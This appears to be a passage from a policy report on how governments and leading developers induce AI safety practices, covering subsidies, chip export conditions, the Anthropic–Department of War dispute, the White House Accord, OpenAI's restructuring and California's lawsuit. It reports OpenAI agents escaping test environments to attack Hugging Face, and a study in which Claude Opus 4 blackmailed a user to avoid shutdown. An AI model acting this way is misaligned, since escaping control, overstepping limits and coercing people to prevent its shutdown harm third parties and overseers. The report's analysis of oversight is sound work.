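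Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 20 per cent tax credit persuades it to spend $110 million. The government loses $22 million in tax and gets $10 million of extra research. If the credit covers only spending above the previous year's level, the same increase costs the government $2 million. But the developer then has another reason to hold back, because spending more this year raises the level it has to exceed next year.

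Arbel's other main proposal is a credit for the customers of AI companies. A business might get back 10 per cent of what it spends on certified models. For a developer that sells $1 billion a year to such customers, certification could be worth up to $100 million a year, more than the $60 million cost of testing in the earlier example. Even after every rival has qualified, a developer that drops out would be at a disadvantage. The credit would also reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, much as credits for efficient appliances led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. The credit depends on reliable certification, though, and some of the properties Arbel wants to certify, such as resistance to deceptive behavior, are among the hardest to test.

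A government can act faster as a customer than a legislature can by passing laws. Arbel suggests giving companies with good safety records priority for federal contracts, quicker security clearance and access to government data. He also recommends public awards, and cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have about half the injury rate of their industries. Only workplaces that already have good safety practices can join, so this figure doesn't show how much the award itself improved safety.

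### Making computing cheaper

A government might instead subsidise computing power, which developers need for both capability and safety work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The paper calculates the Nash equilibria under different assumptions about costs and productivity.

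When the developers are alike, making computing more expensive improves safety if and only if extra computing increases performance faster than it increases safety. Suppose developers respond to a subsidy by doubling the computing they use for each purpose. If this makes their models 80 per cent more powerful but their precautions only 30 per cent more effective, the precautions fall behind. A subsidy improves safety only when the precautions gain more than performance does. Nobody has good estimates of either rate for current AI, so a government can't be confident that a general subsidy would improve safety.

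In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster as low as the government likes, presumably because the recipient can move far ahead of its rivals and still afford precautions. When developers differ in productivity, it is often safer to subsidise the more productive one. They can also differ in caution, meaning how hard they believe safety is to achieve. Subsidising the most cautious developer usually helps if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often reduces overall safety if it is only somewhat more cautious.

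This result suggests that it is risky for governments to reward whichever developer has the best reputation. They would have to measure differences in caution that companies have every reason to exaggerate, and a subsidy large enough to be clearly safe in the model would nearly decide which company wins. A government could reduce the danger by providing computing power only for specified safety work, in a facility where it can check what the developer runs. The developer might then move its own computing power from safety to performance, so the government should also ask it to keep using as much of its own for safety as before.

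### Conditions on chips

The most advanced AI chips rely on American designs, so the US government controls access to a product that foreign developers find hard to replace. The conditions it has attached to chip sales mostly protect security. They require a buyer to guard its data centre, screen its customers, and prevent anyone from stealing a model or passing the chips to a forbidden user. A buyer could meet all of these conditions and still release an untested model. A condition that required safe development would oblige the buyer to test the models it trains.

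In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set conditions on chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have imported chips freely. Most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, though companies could have obtained more chips by meeting security standards. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries facing limits. The reversal also showed buyers that a new president might drop American conditions.

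The Trump administration has preferred individual deals and licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it allowed companies to apply to sell somewhat older chips to China, with a cap on volume, independent checks of the chips and security procedures for the buyers. The published conditions covered who could get the chips and how the chips could be used, but did not cover testing models before release.

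A government could add a safety condition to this kind of deal. Chips are hard to take back after delivery, so the government would do better to send 35,000 chips in batches of 5,000 and confirm before each batch that the buyer had tested its latest models. The government's leverage would shrink with every batch, unless the buyer also wanted the next generation of chips. The condition would be weaker if another country could supply similar chips without it. It also wouldn't apply to an American developer using chips at home, and a foreign government could fairly ask why its companies had to meet a standard that American companies did not.

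### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose combining control of chips with access to markets. Countries would apply both to each other, according to shared standards. The scheme would cover civilian AI and work as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries regulate their own developers and help other countries to do the same.
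2. A group of countries agrees on minimum standards and creates an International AI Organization.
3. The organisation examines each country to see whether it has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies countries, not companies.
4. Members refuse to import products that contain AI from an uncertified country, or that relied on such AI anywhere in their supply chain.
5. Members also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
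6. Eventually, a country may have to adopt these trade restrictions itself in order to be certified.

Within each country, regulators might license developers of models above a certain size, companies that use large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre would lose its licence if it rented computing power to an unlicensed developer. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would cost less than setting up their own agency.

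The last step addresses a common weakness in international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is a burden, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Under this scheme, a member that fails to restrict trade risks losing its own certificate, so punishment happens by default.

Aviation is the closest precedent. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country doesn't meet international safety standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. This suggests that trade penalties help, though countries may attach them to treaties they already intend to keep.

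Aviation was an easier case. An aircraft has to land somewhere, whereas a model can cross a border as a file or answer questions from a server abroad. Governments also want roughly the same thing from aviation safety but have competing interests in AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that some governments might use inspections to learn about rivals' technology, so in their proposal national regulators would inspect the leading developers and the organisation would inspect only the regulators. The organisation would then have to trust regulators whose governments want their own companies to win, and it might not know enough about the latest models to update its standards.

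The scheme also depends on a few large markets. Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year from exports that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $500 million. It gains by joining once members buy more than a quarter of those exports. If members buy 35 per cent and one that buys 15 per cent leaves, the remaining 20 per cent no longer justifies the cost. The exporter may then leave too, which makes membership less valuable for the rest. Trager and colleagues recognise that a key country leaving could start such a cascade, and that the stricter version would need more political will to set up. A smaller group could start with the weaker version, in which members may restrict trade but don't have to.

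### When a government penalises a safety practice

A government can use the same powers to get a developer to abandon a precaution. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited, among other things, using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

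On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The Department was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

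The Department argues that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. An official wrote in a memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government also pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency, and warned that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. WFMD, a local news outlet, reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view,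 the limits on these uses did not prevent anything the Department wanted to do, but left a company with a say in how the military fought.

Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits were contractual terms covering broad areas of use, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

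Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the relevant law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

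In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic influences how Claude behaves by training each new version, and the Department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The dissenting judge thought the law required deliberate subversion, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

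The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

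Neither ruling stops the Department from choosing a supplier that accepts its terms. The same purchasing power that lets a government reward safety also lets it reward a lack of safety. The courts disagreed about a stronger power, which lets the Department make other companies stop using a product in their work for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, notes that Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the agreement itself was worth.

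A penalty of that size can influence developers that never face it. Suppose a developer values a limit on military use at $50 million, because staff and customers approve of it, and expects a designation to cost $1 billion. It does better to drop the limit if it thinks the chance of designation is above 5 per cent. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials made a similar argument in support of a rehearing. They wrote that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Department disliked might lead to a designation. Anthropic's refusal to give way is unusually good evidence that it had internalised these limits, though it may also have expected keeping them to attract customers and staff.

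Supporters of the Department would reply that the case concerns control of the armed forces, not safety in general. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The distinction is fair, because the same administration set up the voluntary review of models only a few months later and so doesn't oppose every precaution. But an official who can exclude a supplier for limiting what its model does can also use that power against precautions unrelated to warfare. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, raises the question of whether a cloud company could receive the same label for threatening to cut off a government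 that doesn't pay its bills.

One law protected Anthropic and the other did not, largely because the first required an adversary while the second covered "any person." A legislature that wants to let officials exclude unsafe suppliers can make misuse less likely by listing the acceptable grounds, requiring evidence about the product itself, and making officials hear the supplier's answer before they act.

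## Changing another developer's institutions from outside

The Department of War penalized Anthropic for two of its rules by excluding the company, but left the people who had written them in charge. Reconstruction instead changes who makes such rules or who can overrule them. For example, once a government has made a developer set up a safety committee that can stop a launch, the government no longer has to reward or punish each decision.

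To set up such a committee inside a company, a government needs authority over the company's structure, which can come from a law, a court order, an approval the company needs, or ownership. It also needs a plan for who sits on the committee, who can dismiss them, what information they receive and what they can stop. Someone inside the company has to run the committee, understand the test results and have the staff's cooperation. The committee also needs time, because employees are likely to treat it as an obstacle until they have planned several launches around it. The Allies had all of this in occupied Germany and Japan, but an outsider dealing with an AI developer usually has only part of it.

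In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last without the staff's support. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An outsider who appointed a new board would depend on the same employees. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so a committee that could show the staff a failed safety test might get more support.

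### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord describes four layers of control, and the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. On 3 December, the companies met administration officials and set dates for the four layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster.

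| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
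| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The board committee may matter most, but its date is the only one that the companies just aim to meet. Suppose the controls detect 90 per cent of serious problems, and the internal team and the auditor each have an independent 80 per cent chance of reporting a detected problem to the committee. At least one of them reports 96 per cent of detected problems. If the committee acts on half of the reported problems, the company deals with 43 per cent of its serious problems. Without the auditor, the figure falls to 36 per cent. With the auditor and a committee that acts on 90 per cent of reported problems, it rises to 78 per cent. According to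 Mondaq, however, the Accord does not specify how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds something serious.

The Accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the AI auditors, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells such audits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's report on the December meeting, *EUA*, says the companies acknowledged the need for auditing standards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither Nvidia nor Musk's AI company was among the Forum members listed earlier, so the Forum may have to admit them or include them some other way.

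OpenAI had already made some progress in November, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are being trained. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

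This is unusually deep access. Apollo's and METR's work comes closest to the audit promised in the Accord, because both will examine whether safeguards and monitoring work. Goodfire's work is more like research help, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. But it had also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and California sued it in the same week, so the Accord may have had little to do with the decision.

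The Accord's four layers are changes to institutions, but they are not reconstruction, because nobody imposed them. The Accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and a company could have refused to sign. It might be inducement under threat of law. The signatories conceded that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same measures, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

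But the White House did little to make the threat credible. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A company that believed him had little reason to fear a federal law. It may have had more to gain from the administration's goodwill, particularly while states were passing their own laws.

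Persuasion explains part of the result too. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already had internal safety teams, and that some executives had been voicing similar concerns for weeks. For them the Accord largely restated what they already did or had promised to do. It is best described as a weak inducement, since those companies gave up little by signing and the others risked little by signing and then doing nothing. The approach isn't new, as President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group in 2023. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

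The best evidence of whether the Accord works will come from the companies that had done least before it. If one of them hires a capable auditor and its board delays a model because of what the auditor finds, the Accord will have achieved more than its terms suggest. If one misses a deadline and the White House does nothing, the others will learn that the threat was empty. Even then, a company that breaks its word could face legal trouble, because a state can sue a developer for deception if it believes the developer has misled the public about its safeguards, as California has done with OpenAI.

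### What OpenAI accepted in order to restructure

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had much more leverage over OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, and both officials supervise charitable assets in their states. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Large investments depended on the change, and either official could have gone to court to oppose it.

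On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware announced that they would let OpenAI's recapitalization proceed. California's Rob Bonta said he had secured concessions after an investigation and extensive negotiations. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists them as the proper use of charitable assets, a commitment to remain in California and an assurance that safety "will be prioritized". Delaware's Kathy Jennings published more detailed conditions the same day.

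Under these conditions the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can require precautions, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings.

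This design suits a developer whose safety staff recommend tests that managers then skip. The managers can't outvote the committee, and the committee doesn't have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold the company wrote for itself. But the two boards were barely separate at first. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were overseeing a board they belonged to.

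Enforcement depends mainly on the two attorneys general, who can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purposes. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against its purpose. But investors who lose money when a release is late have little reason to sue for a longer delay.

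The attorneys general also gave up their best leverage when they let the restructuring go ahead. Like the European Union after it admits a new member, they can no longer withhold the reward and have to rely on lawsuits and the institutions they helped create. A lawsuit is a slow way to correct a committee that asks too few questions, and it requires officials to find out what the committee knew, which is difficult if the company won't tell them.

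Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a research environment. A power to stop releases would therefore not have prevented the attack, though the committee's oversight also covers development. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If that is true, the committee may have had no chance to act. A safety committee needs reports from the test environment while a test is running, because a briefing before launch can come too late.

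### Orders that rebuild a compliance system

In November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta asked a court to impose changes on OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the Foundation and the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

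In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order would matter much more than the fines, because only the order would directly change how OpenAI runs its tests. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants monitoring systems and secure testing environments, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, but it might count many more, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky.

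OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out points to a weakness of such orders. If only one developer has to build secure test environments, it bears an expense that its rivals avoid. That may be fair if its conduct was worse. But if every developer has the same problem, an order against one mostly moves the danger to the others. The state could reduce this effect by seeking similar terms from other developers or by turning the order into a general rule.

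The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a similar remedy on Facebook in 2012, when it ordered the company to set up a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and found the privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. The assessment therefore gave the public little protection, though PwC was checking controls, not searching for every misuse of data.

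In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the first order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stronger order lasting 20 years. It changed several parts of the company at once:

- **The board:** an independent privacy committee oversees the programme. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them.
- **Management:** Facebook appoints compliance officers whom only the privacy committee can remove. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the officers must certify compliance to the FTC, and risk civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.
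- **Product decisions:** staff must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before it launches.
- **The assessor:** the FTC approves the choice of assessor, who must gather evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and report to the privacy committee every quarter.

Each of these changes makes it harder for the chief executive to ignore a problem. Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so a committee that he could replace would have had little independence. The certificates also made him personally responsible for finding out whether the programme worked. Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change the business model behind the violations.

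The results are mixed. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, said in 2023 that it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme. The spending shows effort, but it doesn't show that users' data became safer. The FTC said that year that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. The agency proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

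The second assessor found problems, so the new design appears to have produced more honest reports than the old one. It is harder to tell whether Meta's conduct improved, because the FTC's 2023 accusations included conduct from before the new order took effect, and there is no similar company without an order to compare Meta with.

Corporate monitors raise the same difficulty. A monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who spends several years inside a company after a settlement and reports on whether it is reforming. HSBC accepted one in 2012, when it paid $1.9 billion to settle American charges that included failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money. In 2015 prosecutors told a court that the monitor thought the bank was improving too slowly. They dropped the charges at the end of 2017. Leaked documents later showed that HSBC had moved millions of dollars for a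 fraudulent investment scheme in 2013 and 2014, while the monitor was in place. HSBC said it had met its legal duty to report suspicious activity.

Boeing had no independent monitor after its 2021 settlement over the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Instead, it promised to improve its compliance programme and report on its own progress. In 2024, four months after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken this promise. The promise concerned preventing fraud, not how workers fitted panels, so the case does not show that a monitor would have helped prevent the blowout.

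These cases are too few and too different to show how often monitors succeed. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether such settlements reduced corporate crime. The law professors Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan argued in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017) that prosecutors should impose internal reforms only when managers benefit personally from tolerating misconduct. They think the threat of a fine gives the owners of other companies enough reason to reform. By this reasoning, a monitor can help if managers hide problems from the board, but is an expensive way to influence a board that knows about the problems and has decided they cost too much to fix.

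A court order to an AI developer would have to last long enough to change the company's habits, even though the technology changes every few months. The court could require OpenAI to detect any agent that leaves its test environment and stop it within a set time. It should not prescribe particular monitoring software, which might be useless a year later. The court-appointed monitor would also need technical staff and access to live tests, since a former prosecutor working alone could check the paperwork but might not recognise that an agent had escaped.

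### Taking over the developer

A developer that bought a rival could replace its directors, test its models and cancel an unsafe release without needing a settlement or a court order. Having fewer competitors could also reduce the pressure to hurry, as most of the racing models suggest. But the buyer would need a lot of money and the approval of competition authorities, which can oppose a merger because it removes a rival.

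The buyer would also need the rival's employees to stay. If the best researchers dislike the new rules, they can leave and raise money for another company. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. The buyer might then own the old models but still compete with the people who built them. To keep those researchers, it might have to make concessions on the same practices that motivated the purchase.

Ownership also makes the buyer's incentives more important. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named the members. DeepMind later spent years seeking a legal structure that would give it more independence. Google, as the owner, had the power to refuse this safeguard, and it ended the talks in 2021. An acquisition spreads a safety practice only if the buyer cares more about the practice than the acquired company does, and continues to care after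 the purchase.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI proposed something close to a voluntary takeover. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping the promise would leave the leading project with one fewer rival and with more researchers and computing power for safety.

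The promise is a poor basis for a plan, though, because OpenAI decides whether the other project is close enough and careful enough. The trigger could also fail in a close race, when it would be most useful. If success means getting there first, and three developers are equally likely to do so, each has at most a one-in-three chance, which is too low to meet the condition. OpenAI could instead read success to mean getting there by the trigger's date, whether or not the project is first, but then several projects might qualify at once and it would have to choose which to help. To make the promise more believable, OpenAI could let an independent panel decide when the condition is met, and agree beforehand on how it would transfer staff and computers. Antitrust law could be an obstacle here too.

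OpenAI's charter came closest to being tested in 2023, when directors approached Anthropic about a merger after the board dismissed Altman, and Anthropic declined. The board was dealing with a crisis it had caused, so the episode provides little evidence of how the charter would work in a race.

A government could also buy shares in a developer. The Cairo Review notes that in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading laboratories, and that his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Owning shares does not necessarily bring control. The US government acquired about 10 per cent of Intel but no seat on its board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would let the government profit from a risky release but would not give it the power to stop the release.

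A smaller but better designed stake could do more. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters. A government with a golden share in an AI developer could block the release of a model that failed an agreed test, while private owners continued to pay for the research.

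The Cairo Review predicts that American government control of AI developers will grow in stages, with full nationalisation probably coming last. The government would first demand information, such as test results and incident reports. It would then make permission conditional, for example by limiting who can use a model. Next, it would bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. It would seriously consider seizing a company only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Events that could speed this up include a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI and a Chinese breakthrough.

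This is a forecast, and some of the early steps can happen without a plan. Before the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited. No settled procedure existed for resolving the disagreement, and The Cairo Review describes officials, cloud companies and laboratories improvising one. A developer under that kind of control can't easily build an institution around it, because nobody has told the developer what evidence would satisfy the government.

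China's government has more power over its companies but also has reasons not to take them over. It can already influence them through registration and data rules, public contracts and access to computing power. The Cairo Review argues that seizing a leading laboratory could drive away the engineers and damage the commercial incentives that made it successful. The government's authority over a laboratory, like the OpenAI board's authority in 2023, is less useful if the staff leave.

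### Whether an imposed institution can last

Directors may come to side with the managers they supervise, because they get most of their information from the company, meet its executives regularly and may want to be reappointed. The rules for Facebook's privacy committee partly address this by making its members hard to dismiss and giving the committee reports from someone outside management. A safety committee could also have its own budget for technical advice and the right to speak directly to a regulator. Directors who are hard to dismiss may still be timid or mistaken, so fixed terms are better than permanent appointments.

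An imposed body can also be ineffective, as when a committee meets every quarter, reads a favourable report and changes nothing. Part of the problem comes from letting a company choose and pay its own auditor, and good experimental evidence supports a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

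The companies that signed the Accord could copy this arrangement by paying into a fund and letting an independent body assign the assessors. Assessing an advanced model would be harder than measuring smoke, because few organisations can do it and experts may disagree about the result. California has begun to address the quality of auditors with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating them. A regulator could also look for faults in the whole institution before a real incident by secretly arranging for a test agent to break a rule and checking whether a report reaches the board committee.

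A government that can restructure a developer may also use that authority to remove safeguards. The Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and a government with a majority on Anthropic's board could have voted to remove them. A later government might also remove safeguards in good faith, believing that the country needs faster development more than another test.

One defence is to let the outsider add precautions but not remove them. OpenAI's committee, for example, can halt a release that the company's thresholds allow. A golden share could let a government block an unsafe release but not order one. Legislators could give this power to an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military, and let the developer challenge its decisions in court. The developer should keep the right to revise its own tests, subject to the committee's approval, because the government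 couldn't remove a precaution that turned out to be useless. These protections are weakest under full public ownership, because a government that owns the company can dismiss the committee.

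## Persuading other developers by argument, evidence and example

Any leader can try to change what a follower's managers and scientists believe, even a leader with no authority over the follower, such as a small developer or a government dealing with a company abroad. But the follower can listen and do nothing.

### Ways to reach a follower's decision-makers

A leader can publish evidence of danger. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave AI models the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he backed down. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that he wanted to educate people about the risks with a demo "as shockingly harmful as possible", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*

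The result made headlines and came up in Congress, but sceptics criticised it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that researchers can easily steer a model towards a shocking result. Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that most papers of this kind lack basic scientific rigour. A leader that wants to convince a rival's scientists should publish the control conditions and failed attempts along with the alarming transcript.

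Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her company's model could give an attacker real help. A test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags hers, her estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If the test instead flagged 60 per cent of harmless models, her estimate should rise only to 14 per cent. Trust matters as much as the quality of the test. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader would report an alarming result from the better test whatever it found, her estimate should rise only to 16 per cent.

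Anthropic (2026) describes a problem much like that of the weaker test. Its models pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk of them helping to make a biological weapon is low. But the tests do not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers test the model.

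A leader can also show that a practice is affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company says the cost to its operations was reasonable and that other companies have since introduced similar filters. Such evidence helps persuade followers that overestimate the cost of safety, but it helps less with those that have thinner profits or fewer engineers than the leader.

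Researchers can influence each other by comparing methods or by changing employers. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI and considered herself one of its most openly critical employees. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that she left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests, and founded what became METR, which worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI safety team, moved to Anthropic in 2024, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. Such a move brings knowledge to the new employer but leaves fewer people at the old one who will argue for safety.

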